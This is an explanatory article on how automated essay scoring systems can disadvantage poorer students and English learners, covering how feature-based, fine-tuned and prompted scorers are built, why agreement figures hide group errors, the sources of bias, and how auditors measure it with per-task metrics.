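# Socioeconomic and language-proficiency bias in automated essay scoring: how it arises, how to measure it and how to reduce it

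## How automated essay scoring works and whose scores are at issue

Automated essay scoring software is designed to give an essay the same score a trained human rater would. The idea dates from the 1960s, when Project Essay Grade estimated essay quality from surface measurements such as length and sentence patterns. School systems and testing companies now use such software on a large scale. In spring 2024, Texas used a scoring engine on 9.7 million answers from its state reading and writing tests, and Government Technology reports that New Jersey's new state tests use one too.

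Automated essay scoring systems learn from writing and judgments that people produced earlier. They can therefore learn patterns that raise or lower the scores of poorer students, students still learning English, or speakers of particular first languages for reasons unrelated to how well those students write. Detecting this bias requires understanding how developers build a scorer, what its accuracy figures mean, and how schools and testing companies assign students to these groups.

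### From rated essays to a working scorer

Test designers first write a rubric, which describes what an essay must do to earn each score. For STAAR, Texas's school testing program, educators then choose "anchor responses", real student answers that clearly illustrate each score point (Texas Education Agency, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses*, 2023). Human raters study the anchors, practice on further examples and must pass a qualification set before they score anything that counts. A STAAR essay can earn up to three points for the development and organization of ideas and up to two for language conventions.

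A developer then fits a model to essays that raters have scored. Texas's engine was trained on a field sample of 3,000 responses that went through two rounds of human scoring, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the vendor, Cambium Assessment, uses 70% of the scored responses to fit the engine's models and 15% to fit the step that combines them. It keeps the other 15% out of training to compare the engine's scores with human scores. If agreement is good enough, the engine scores new essays. Cambium also refits the engine on fresh answers from the current test and then rescores everything.

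The checking step can make a system look better than it is. In 2024 the answers available for refitting were mostly ones on which the two human raters had agreed, which made human agreement look higher than it was. For the short-answer questions, the agency therefore calculated human agreement from a fuller sample. The engine was presumably also trained on the clearer cases.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS, 2013), which produces the TOEFL and GRE exams, described a human rater as taking in the information in a text, connecting it with prior knowledge and making a judgment. The model is fitted only to the scores that result from this process, so its working definition of a good essay is whatever the raters scored highly.

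### Three kinds of scorer

Suppose a student answers the question of whether schools should start later in the day:

> School should start later. Many student is tired in morning and cannot learn good. My brother work at night and sleep four hours. If school start at nine, he will listen more.

The paragraph makes a claim, gives a reason, offers an example and draws a consequence. It also has seven grammatical slips in 32 words.

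**Feature-based scorers** turn the text into measurements that people have chosen. ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* measures, among other things, vocabulary, the proportion of errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, organization and development, and idiomatic phrasing. The developer then looks for the weights that bring a formula's output as close as possible to the human scores in the training essays:

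score = b₀ + b₁ × (feature 1) + b₂ × (feature 2) + …

An invented formula might start at 2.0, add 0.01 for every word and subtract 5 times the number of errors per word. The student's 32-word paragraph, with its seven errors, would score 2.0 + 0.32 − 1.09, or about 1.2. If the student corrected the errors, the score would rise to 2.3, although the argument would not have changed. Real engines use many more features, but an auditor can still find out which measurement lowered the student's score the most. However, ETS says that e-rater "doesn't have the ability to read", and its scoring differs from that of people. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 study in which e-rater was less severe than human raters on language errors and overvalued organization and development. The student might therefore gain from e-rater's leniency on errors but lose points for writing so little.

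**Fine-tuned scorers** don't use the hand-built list. Developers start with a language model that has learned the patterns of written English from a very large body of text, then train it further on scored essays. Many of these scorers use BERT, which Google released in 2018, or one of its descendants. The model splits the paragraph into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. A final layer converts those numbers into a score. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference between that score and the human one.

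The training sample heavily affects what such a model can learn. The 17,307 essays used in *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) were scored on a six-point scale, and 6,280 of them had a score of 3 while only 156 had a 6. Most BERT-type models also accept no more than 512 tokens, so the end of a longer essay is cut off unless the developer works around the limit.

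Larger models are trained the same way. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a version of Google's open Gemma model trained on 480 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Each training example contained the rubric, the essay question, the essay and the human score, such as 3.5, with no explanation. If raters had given our student a 2, the example would not show whether the 2 reflected "many student is", the thin support or the length. The model can use anything in the text that helps predict the score.

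**Prompted scorers** do not need to be trained on scored essays. The user gives a general language model, of the sort behind ChatGPT, an instruction containing the rubric, the essay task and the student's paragraph, and asks for a score. A program then extracts the number from the reply. The model's standard for good writing comes from its general training, and local raters' judgments affect the score only if the instruction includes some scored examples. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result is sensitive to the wording of the instruction and to how the software generates and extracts the answer. The late-start paragraph could get a 2 under one wording and a 3 under another.

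Commercial systems often mix these approaches. Texas's engine combines measurements of writing quality with features that capture the meaning of a response. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) describes how the Duolingo English Test uses language model ratings for only one narrow component of writing, so they can affect the overall score only through that component. This limit is meant to keep scoring accountable, because it is much harder to establish why a language model gave an essay a certain score when the model scores the whole essay directly.

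### What an agreement figure can hide

Developers usually report accuracy as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement between two sets of scores. It is 1 when the scores match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. Because it squares each disagreement, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss.

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores of each essay) ÷ (average squared difference expected by chance)

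The chance figure is the average squared difference when every human score is paired with every machine score, including scores for different essays. The twelve essays below are invented and scored on a six-point scale. Four are by English learners, students whom their schools officially classify as still acquiring English.

| Writers | Human scores | Machine scores, same order | Average squared difference | Expected by chance | QWK |
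|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight other students | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.94 |
| Four English learners | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| All twelve | | | 0.42 | 4.08 | 0.90 |

The machine's score differs from the human score by one point on five of the twelve essays and matches it on the other seven, so the squared differences add up to 5 and average 0.42. If every human score is paired with every machine score, the squared differences across the 144 pairings average 4.08. QWK is 1 − 0.42 ÷ 4.08, or 0.90.

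That would be an excellent result. Texas asks for a QWK of at least 0.70 on essays, and when two human raters there scored the same essays on the same part of the rubric, their QWK ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. The fine-tuning method that Gayed used reached 0.83 on 360 essays kept out of training. It reached 0.70 on 12,100 essays about eight new essay tasks, though on a coarser three-level scale, so new topics may not explain the whole drop. In 2023, prompting alone with GPT-3, a model now several generations old, gave a QWK of 0.39 on the same 12,100 essays.

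Yet for the four English learners in the table, the machine does no better than chance, which the overall QWK of 0.90 obscures. Part of this poor result comes from the measure itself. The English learners' scores all lie between 1 and 3, a range so narrow that even randomly paired scores differ little, so small errors lower QWK sharply. Their average squared error is three times that of the other students, which is bad, but less so than the drop in QWK from 0.94 to 0 suggests. Because QWK squares errors, it cannot show whether a machine scores a group too high or too low, so auditors also compare average scores.

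Something similar happens in real data. On Texas's grade 10 essay, the engine's QWK for language conventions was 0.82 in a random sample, but 0.38 among the essays it had flagged as uncertain, about 12% of the total. The flagged essays are not a student group, and the Texas Education Agency found nearly equal QWKs across student groups in the random sample. But the results show that a high overall QWK can coexist with very poor scoring on some essays.

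In *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, Yang, Raković and colleagues compared nine scoring methods on essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. A feature-based method and a neural network had almost the same average agreement with human scores (QWK of 0.733 and 0.739), so a buyer who looked only at QWK would have picked the neural network. Students' economic status helped explain the gap between machine and human scores on 2 of 12 essay tasks for the feature-based method and on 10 of 12 for the neural network. The average size of the neural network's errors differed by 0.31 of a point between better-off and poorer students.

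### How schools and testing companies record the groups

In American school data, students count as economically disadvantaged if they are eligible for federal assistance programs, typically free or reduced-price school meals. This yes-or-no label groups children in deep poverty with those just under the income limit, and children just over the limit with those from wealthy families. It doesn't record the parents' education or whether there are books in the house. In the Texas random sample, the label covered 59.1% of responses, too broad a group to treat as sharing a single experience of poverty.

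Schools classify students as English learners on the basis of language assessments and remove the label once a student is proficient enough. Texas calls these students "emergent bilingual", and they wrote 23.4% of the responses in the sample. The group therefore loses its most proficient members, who are then counted in the comparison group. Researchers do not always use this definition consistently. Yang and colleagues describe the same variable in their dataset as native versus non-native speakers, although many non-native speakers are fluent and no school would classify them as English learners. They also dropped more than 4,000 essays because demographic information was missing, and students with missing records may well differ from the rest.

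Studies usually group people who take tests of English as a second language by their first language, which the testing company records at registration. The main public collection, TOEFL11, has 1,100 essays from each of eleven first-language groups, all from 2006 and 2007. First language is a poor guide to how long someone has studied English or in what kind of school. An Arabic speaker may come from Casablanca or Kuwait, and many Hindi speakers were educated entirely in English.

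The labels overlap, and in American schools English learners are disproportionately poor. The Texas report gives separate results for economically disadvantaged students and emergent bilingual students, so readers cannot tell how the engine scores students who are both. An apparent language effect may be partly an effect of poverty, or the reverse.

### Score gaps, scoring bias and what a test measures

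A score gap is the difference between two groups' average scores, whatever its cause. Scoring bias is a systematic difference in how a system scores essays of equal quality from different groups. In the twelve-essay table, the raters gave English learners an average of 2.0 and other students 3.5, a gap of 1.5 points. The machine gave them 1.75 and 3.5, a gap of 1.75. Only the extra 0.25 points could come from the machine itself, and with four essays that could easily be chance. The other 1.5 points may reflect real differences in writing, unfair scoring by the raters, or both, and comparing the machine with the raters cannot show which.

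Score gaps between language groups can be very large in real data. In TOEFL11, raters placed 61.2% of German speakers' essays in the top band, against 17.1% of Japanese speakers'. Gayed attributes this gap to genuine differences in English proficiency between the two groups, and looks for bias only by comparing essays within the same band.

Whether two essays are of "equal quality" depends on the construct, the ability a test is designed to measure. A feature of the text is construct-irrelevant if it affects scores without being part of that ability. In a writing test, command of English is part of the construct. Two of the five points on a Texas essay are for language conventions, and the student who wrote "many student is" should lose some of them, as should a native speaker who wrote the same words. The other three points are for ideas, and the student's claim, reason and example should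 earn as many of those points as they would in perfect grammar.

Now suppose the same student writes in a science test, "Ice float because it is less dense than water." Texas scores science answers from 0 to 2 against a rubric specific to each question. The student's science is right, and a scorer that took off a point for "float" would be measuring English in a science test. Some language is still part of the construct, since a student may fairly lose credit for confusing density with weight. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure as relevant in a writing or language test but construct-irrelevant when the system is scoring a competency such as collaboration.

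Grammar, vocabulary and ideas are easier to separate in a rubric than in a model. Huang and colleagues tested this on 25 language models with essays from a Taiwanese English exam. They used software to make good essays worse in one respect, such as grammar, and then altered the models' internal activity in the direction associated with better grammar or, for comparison, better vocabulary. Both changes moved the score by about the same amount, with the matching change ahead by roughly 2% of the effect. The same was true of the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters. These were general models that had not been fine-tuned for scoring, and the study used only 75 responses, so a purpose-built scorer may do better. If it does not, grammar mistakes can also lower the score for ideas, and the scorer may still agree well with human raters because they are prone to the same spillover.

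## How bias enters the scores

An automated scorer that lowers a student's score for ideas because of grammar errors may have learned to do so from the human raters whose scores it was trained on. It may also have learned this from the web text used to train the underlying language model, or because its training examples included too few good essays with grammar errors. Each cause produces a different pattern in the scores, and some raise a disadvantaged group's scores instead of lowering them.

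### Raters' mistakes become the answer key

Suppose raters give English learners half a point less than other students for equally good essays, and English learners wrote a quarter of the training essays. If nothing in the text distinguished the two groups, the model would have to spread the deduction over everyone, scoring every essay about 0.13 of a point too low. But if English learners' essays contain recognizable phrases, the model can learn to subtract up to half a point from any new essay that contains them.

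For an early test in Brazil, Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (*Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, 2018) collected 1,840 essays that high school students had written for a standardized national exam. One rater had scored each essay and justified the score in a comment. A linguist drew up lists of Portuguese expressions that suggest a rater's personal stance, such as words of regret, hedges and intensifiers, and the researchers measured how close each comment came to each list. They treated a score as suspect if its comment was unusual among comments on essays where model and rater had disagreed by the same amount. Then they retrained five kinds of scoring model without the most suspect essays.

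Whether dropping suspect training essays helped depended on who had scored the test essays. Against ordinary raters' scores, the best scorer's QWK fell from 0.446 to 0.393 when the researchers dropped the most suspect 10% of training essays, and it kept falling as they dropped more. The researchers also tested on 50 essays to which three linguists with doctorates, working without a time limit, had given similar scores. Against those scores, QWK rose from 0.521 to 0.571 when the researchers dropped 30% of the training essays, so a developer who checked only against the ordinary raters would have rejected the scorer that agreed more closely with the linguists.

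The Brazilian study by Amorim and colleagues relied on only fifty essays on which experts agreed, and these were probably easier to score than most. The wording of a rater's comment is also an indirect sign of bias. The researchers had no information on the students' backgrounds, so they could not show that raters had disadvantaged any particular group. They found that biased ratings could be too high as well as too low. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) still cites the study as its evidence that scoring systems inherit rater bias.

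Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, used 20,759 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. They trained one statistical model on the human scores of economically disadvantaged students and another on those of better-off students, then applied both to the same essays by disadvantaged students. The model trained on better-off students' scores rated these essays about 0.03 points higher, which is 5% of the 0.67-point gap between the two groups. Raters therefore seem to have rewarded much the same qualities in both groups. But a rater who is too harsh on errors such as "many student is" will be too harsh whoever makes them, so both models would learn the same deduction and comparing them would not reveal it.

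To find inherited bias, an auditor needs new scores from careful raters who know nothing about the writers. Comparing these with the machine's scores may show that the machine scored a group too low or too high, depending on how the original raters erred.

### Length and vocabulary stand in for quality

Software can count words far more easily than judge an argument, and the features it can count often correlate with family income. In Kunievsky and Pertusi's collection, better-off students wrote 451 words on average and economically disadvantaged students 368. The better-off students also used slightly longer words, a somewhat more varied vocabulary and about 50% more nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"). Human raters gave the better-off students' essays an average score of 3.65 on a six-point scale and the disadvantaged students' essays 2.98.

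In the invented formula from the previous section, each word adds 0.01 of a point. The better-off students' 83 extra words would add 0.83 of a point to their scores, more than the gap in human scores. A real formula has many other features and gives length a smaller weight, but any positive weight on length still favors students who write more, even when the extra words don't improve their essays.

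Human scores closely follow essay length, so a model trained on them can learn to rely on it. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and word counts in ASAP 2.0, a public collection of student essays. Part of that correlation is legitimate, since students need space to develop their ideas. Prompted scorers, which have not been trained on those raters' scores, depend on length much less. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared 18 language models with human raters and found that the correlation with length was 0.73 for the human scores and 0.42 for the median model. Among essays to which the median model gave similar scores, the longer ones still tended to get higher human scores. The raters may have been rewarding fuller reasoning that the models missed, or they may simply have preferred longer essays, and the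 correlation cannot show which.

When a buyer compares systems, a scorer that gives less credit for length may agree less well with human raters for that reason alone. Across the seven essay tasks in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the models agreed best with raters on the tasks where human scores depended least on length.

Kunievsky and Pertusi's models suggest that a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the problem. A model that used only 355 measurements of style explained 71% of the variation in human scores for disadvantaged students and 75% for better-off students. Adding a BERT representation of the essay to capture its content raised those figures to only 73% and 76%. Yet the style-only model placed more of the disadvantaged students' essays at the bottom of the scale than the fuller model did.

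To estimate how much of the gap came from style, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite every essay at several levels of polish while keeping its arguments, then scored the results with their models. Differences in content accounted for 69% of the gap and differences in style for 26%, or about 0.17 of a point. The share due to style rose from around 25% in grade 6 to over 40% in grade 11. These figures depend on GPT-4o's ability to change an essay's style without changing its content, which only GPT-4o checked. Some of the 0.17 is a fair reward for good expression in a writing test, but in a science or history test most of it would be unrelated to what the test is meant to measure.

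An automated scorer can also introduce bias through the way it combines its measurements. On an older version of the GRE, the American graduate school entrance exam, ETS's e-rater and human raters gave some demographic groups noticeably different average scores. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, concluded that the raters appeared to follow conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. For example, a rater might decide that an essay without a position cannot score above 3, however fluent it is. In a weighted sum, length and fluency can make up for the missing position. This favors groups that tend to write long, fluent essays with little argument over students who argue well in few words. At the time, ETS used e-rater only to check human scores, which kept these differences from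 harming test-takers' results.

An auditor can detect this kind of bias by comparing essays that received the same human score. If the machine scores the short essays lower than the long ones, or marks down those with plain vocabulary, it is giving length or vocabulary more weight than the raters did.

### Strong answers by English learners are scarce

Fine-tuned scorers need examples of good work, but very few of those examples come from English learners. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied short answers to eighth-grade questions on California's state science test, where raters score each answer 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers. On a typical question, only 3.76% of their answers earned a 2, so top-scoring answers by English learners made up about half a percent of all answers.

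Training minimizes the average error over all answers, so errors on a small group have little effect on it. If 1,000 training answers include five top-scoring answers by English learners, and the model scores each of those five a point too low, their squared errors add up to 5. If correcting them moved the other 995 scores a tenth of a point away from the human scores, the squared errors there would add up to 9.95. The average error would therefore be lower if the five scores stayed wrong. The model learns what a top answer looks like almost entirely from fluent writers, and may treat their phrasing as part of what makes an answer good.

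Wang and colleagues measured the effect on five questions with about 200,000 answers each. They fine-tuned BERT on only 1% of the training answers, to imitate a smaller test, and repeated the process ten times. Then they compared how often each group received a 2 from the model and from the raters. The amount by which the model widens the gap in top scores is the sum of two differences:

widening = (unearned 2s given to other students − unearned 2s given to English learners) + (earned 2s missed for English learners − earned 2s missed for other students)

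Each term is a share of all the answers in its group. The model widened the gap between groups in the raters' scores on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap. Overall QWK ranged from 0.90 to 0.96.

The harm from a widening of one percentage point may fall on very few students. If 4% of English learners deserve a 2 and the whole point comes from 2s that the model missed, a quarter of that 4% lose the score they earned. That is the worst case, since some of the widening may come from unearned 2s for other students. The widening barely shows in the two groups' average scores, where the model increased the gap by between 0.003 and 0.028 on the 0-to-2 scale.

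Scarcity may not be the only cause, because adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners clearly reduced the widening on only three of the five questions. The study also used short science answers, where command of English matters little. Essay collections have a similar but milder shortage. In Kunievsky and Pertusi's collection, 8.5% of economically disadvantaged students scored 5 or 6, against 24.5% of the others, so it would still include several hundred strong essays by disadvantaged students.

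### Web text ties standard English to quality

Before training a language model on web pages, developers often filter out those that look low in quality. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter rates a page by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and popular web articles rather than random web text. The researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, and articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas received higher ratings.

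Each effect was modest, but several together could make a large difference. Where local home values were twice as high, the average rating was one percentage point higher. Opinion pieces that used "I" or "you" were rated five points lower than those that didn't, which matters because many essay tasks ask students to write from experience. When Gururangan and colleagues applied the filter to 12,100 TOEFL essays, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores.

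Some varieties of English hardly appear in the filtered text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 large training collections for African American Language, a variety many Black Americans use that has its own consistent grammar. It accounted for as little as 0.007% of the documents, and most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that written Chicano English and non-native English are probably underrepresented too.

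Rarity alone doesn't explain why a model would give such writing a lower score. The proposed explanation is that formal English in training data comes mostly from edited, authoritative text and informal English from comment threads and social media posts, so models learn to associate informality with low quality. Consistent with this, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested favored standard American continuations even after text in African American English. Models may make similar associations with a writer's circumstances. In an experiment by Warr, reviewed in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), ChatGPT scored identical student writing alongside different descriptions of the student, and gave lower scores when the description mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming public school.

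### The same answers in different English

The best way to isolate a penalty for style is to keep the content of an answer fixed and change only how it is written. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, did this in three subjects. They wrote answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 Python programming questions and 20 essay tasks on social topics, all in standard academic English. They then rewrote each answer in three ways:

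- with errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation;
- in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides");
- in phrasing typical of non-native speakers ("2x is becoming 8").

Two open models released in 2024, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the 60 originals and the 180 rewrites from 1 to 10. The instructions told them to judge content only, and not to penalize grammar, spelling, style, informal language or nonstandard English. The essays lost points anyway:

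| Rewritten essays | LLaMA: average points lost | LLaMA: Cohen's d | Qwen: average points lost | Qwen: Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

Cohen's d measures effect size. Here it is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses across the 20 essays, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. LLaMA's value of 4.25 reflects a penalty that was both large and very consistent, with a standard deviation of only about 0.45 of a point.

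All six differences for essays were statistically significant, but only one of the twelve for mathematics and programming was. In that case, Qwen graded mathematics answers with non-native phrasing 0.40 points lower.

Jadhav and colleagues attribute the contrast to the nature of the subjects. A model can check that x = 4 is correct however the student words it, but an essay has no answer to check, so style has more room to influence the score. That is plausible, but the models may also have failed to distinguish between mathematics answers. Both gave most of these answers near-perfect scores, and those scores had essentially no correlation with the ones the researchers had assigned. A small penalty for style would not show if an answer would easily get a 10 anyway, so the results don't establish that the models graded mathematics fairly.

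The essay results also need careful interpretation, because style is harder to separate from content in an argument than in an equation. An argumentative essay written in slang may be less persuasive, and a rater in a writing test could fairly take points off for it. The models were told not to, so they failed to apply the standard they were given. But no human rater scored the rewritten essays under the same instructions, so nobody knows how many points a person trying to ignore style would have taken off.

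Neither model was trained on essays scored for a school or testing company, so local raters' habits can't explain the penalty. The most likely source is the models' general training. The researchers suggest that Qwen's more multilingual training may have reduced its penalty for non-native phrasing. However, Qwen penalized every kind of rewrite less than LLaMA did, and its penalty for non-native phrasing was about three-quarters of its penalty for informal language, much the same ratio as LLaMA's. Qwen may just be a more lenient grader overall.

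The researchers wrote all the answers themselves and applied each kind of rewriting uniformly, rather than in the amounts found in real students' work. The experiment therefore shows that style alone can lower a score, but not how much it would lower an actual English learner's score.

### Scores move toward an average

A scorer can also put strong writers from a low-scoring group at a disadvantage when its raters are fair and its measurements are sound. Any essay gives only imperfect evidence of the score it deserves. A model trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average human score of all the training essays that look alike to it. If essays that look like a 5 include some that raters scored 4, the model will predict something below 5 for all of them. The psychologist Truman Kelley drew attention to the implications for testing in the 1920s, as *Regression To The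 Mean Fallacies* notes. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

predicted score = reliability × score suggested by the evidence + (1 − reliability) × average score

Reliability is the share of the variation in the evidence that reflects real differences in quality rather than noise. Suppose an essay deserves a 5, and the model's evidence points to 5 with a reliability of 0.8. The average score across all essays is 3.3. One group wrote a quarter of the essays and averages 2.5, so the other writers average 3.57.

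| What the model can tell about the writer | Average used | Calculation | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3.3 | 4.66 |
| Belongs to the lower-scoring group | 2.5 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2.5 | 4.50 |
| Belongs to the other group | 3.57 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3.57 | 4.71 |

A writer who is recognizable as a member of the lower-scoring group loses 0.16 of a point, and an identical essay by someone outside the group scores 0.21 higher. This requires only some trace of the writer's background in the text, not a hostile rater or a group label in the data. Such traces are common, as later sections show. In the California science answers, a simple classifier using BERT's representations was given pairs of answers with the same score, one by an English learner and one by another student, and could tell which was which about 80% of the time.

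The loss grows as test scores become less reliable. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) confirmed in a simulation that lower reliability moves the best prediction further toward the average. At a reliability of 0.75, the same essay gets 4.58 from a model that has no information about the writer and 4.38 from one that detects the writer's group. If the test reports whole numbers, these scores round to 5 and 4.

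Comparing group averages would not reveal this error. When the model moves everyone toward 3.3, the lower-scoring group's average rises from 2.5 to 2.66, so the model seems to favor the group. When it moves the group toward its own average, that average stays at 2.5 and the scoring looks fair, although the group's strongest writers score even lower than before. The error appears at the extremes, where the group's best essays score too low and its weakest too high.

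Prompted scorers compress the scale much more than this. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that human raters scored 6 and 2.15 to those that raters scored 1, shrinking a five-point gap to less than two points. The median model gave a 5 or 6 to just 3% of the essays that raters scored 5 or 6. *MAGIC* (2025) found the same clustering around the middle when Google's Gemma 3 scored GRE essays. These models had not been trained to minimize error against human scores, so the compression must have a different cause, which is less clear.

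When a model pulls scores toward a single overall average, it scores strong writers too low and weak writers too high. Because better-off students earn more of the top scores, this can narrow the average gap between rich and poor students while still lowering the scores of the best disadvantaged writers. The effect is probably largest for short essays, because they give the model less evidence and it relies more on the average. Economically disadvantaged students tend to write shorter essays, so a strong writer among them could lose points for brevity even if the model gives no credit for length.

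## Measuring bias in a scoring system

A scorer that pulls scores toward the average can underrate a group's strongest writers while the group's average stays the same or even rises, so a single measure can't show that a scorer is unbiased. An auditor first chooses the groups to compare, then collects essays that have both human scores and group labels, computes several measures for each essay task, tests whether the differences could be due to chance, and interprets the differences that remain.

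These steps cover only part of fairness. *Educational Measurement* (2026) lists the four views of fairness in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American rulebook for test makers: fair treatment of test-takers, access to the ability being tested, lack of measurement bias, and valid interpretation and use of scores. Comparing machine scores with human scores bears on measurement bias, but it would not reveal that some students had never typed an essay before the test, or that a school used the scores for a purpose they don't suit.

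### Choosing the groups and the essays

The auditor should choose the groups before looking at any scores, because someone who tries enough ways of dividing students will find a difference somewhere by chance. Economic disadvantage and English learner status overlap, so it helps to compare four groups: students with both labels, only the first, only the second, and neither. Groups can also be based on testing conditions. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, point to evidence that screen resolution can affect test scores.

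Some advantages are fair. On an English test, people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage over those whose first language doesn't. Madnani and colleagues consider this acceptable, because reading the alphabet is part of knowing English.

For a system in use, the essays should be a random sample from the test the system scores, and the developer must have kept them out of training. Two human raters should independently score at least some of them. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) studied an English test in which 568 of 11,532 test-takers had two human scores.

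Researchers comparing scoring methods usually rely on public collections instead, four of which include group labels. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* introduced PERSUADE 2.0, and *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASAP 2.0. *Measuring second language proficiency using the … (ELLIPSE) Corpus* (Crossley, Tian and colleagues) described ELLIPSE. The fourth, TOEFL11, is the collection of TOEFL essays used in earlier sections, which Blanchard (2014) released under license in *ETS Corpus of Non-Native Written English*.

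| Collection | Essays | Human scores | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE 2.0 | Over 25,000 argumentative essays on 15 tasks, US grades 6 to 12 | One score from 1 to 6 | Economic disadvantage, English learner status, race or ethnicity, gender, disability |
| ASAP 2.0 | About 25,000 argumentative essays based on source texts, US secondary schools | Consistent rubrics | Demographic data |
| ELLIPSE | About 6,500 essays on 29 tasks, all by English learners, grades 8 to 12 | An overall score and six language skills, from two raters | Economic disadvantage, race or ethnicity, gender |
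| TOEFL11 | 12,100 essays on eight topics, 1,100 per language | Low, medium or high | Eleven first languages |

PERSUADE 2.0 is the most useful collection for questions about poverty, because an auditor can separate poverty from English learner status within the same essay task. It doesn't record students' first languages. ASAP 2.0 adds demographic data, which the original ASAP collection lacked. Madnani and colleagues had to make up the writers' first languages to demonstrate a fairness report on the original essays. An auditor who trains on one of these collections and tests on another should first check that the same essays don't appear in both. The training data of general language models may also include public essays, so these models could agree with the human scores more closely than they would on a new test.

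ELLIPSE contains only essays by English learners, so it can't show whether a scorer treats them differently from other students. Borrowing a comparison group from PERSUADE 2.0 wouldn't help, because the tasks and rubrics differ. ELLIPSE is useful for the narrower question of whether poverty makes a further difference among English learners, about 70% of whom are economically disadvantaged in this collection.

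TOEFL11 has no information about income, and its three score bands are broad. Raters placed German speakers' essays in the top band more than three times as often as Japanese speakers'. If quality follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, these shares imply that the German speakers' top-band essays are better on average by nearly 0.4 of a standard deviation. An accurate scorer with a finer scale would reproduce this difference, and an auditor comparing essays within the band could mistake it for bias against Japanese speakers.

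### Computing the measures for each essay task

Pooling essays from different tasks can create a difference between groups that exists in none of the tasks. Suppose a scorer rates every essay about cell phones 0.2 of a point too low and every essay about space travel correctly. If 80% of the English learners but only 20% of the other students wrote about cell phones, the pooled results would show English learners losing an average of 0.16 of a point and the others losing 0.04. The scorer would seem biased although it treated the two groups identically on both tasks. Evaluators should therefore compute the measures separately for each task and then average them.

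All the usual measures start from the error on each essay, which is the machine score minus the human score. The table applies these measures to the twelve invented essays from the first section, four of which are by English learners.

| Measure | English learners | Other students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 2.00 | 3.50 | −1.50 |
| Average machine score | 1.75 | 3.50 | −1.75 |
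| Overall score difference: average error | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| SMD: average error ÷ standard deviation of all human scores (1.47) | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Overall score accuracy: average squared error | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error: average error, ignoring its sign | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Conditional score difference: gap in machine scores at the same human score | | | −0.38 |

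The change in the score gap is the gap in machine scores minus the gap in human scores. With two groups, it always has the same size as the overall score difference, so a report needs only one of these measures. The squared and absolute errors are equal here because no essay is off by more than one point. On real data they differ, and the squared error gives more weight to large errors.

The best-known limits are those for the standardized mean difference (SMD), from a 2012 framework by the ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer. According to Casabianca and colleagues, the framework allows an SMD of up to 0.15 between machine and human scores overall, but an SMD above 0.10 in either direction for any one group calls for investigation. Even the 0.10 limit allows a group to lose an average of 0.15 of a point when the standard deviation is 1.47, as if the machine had taken a full point from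 one essay in seven.

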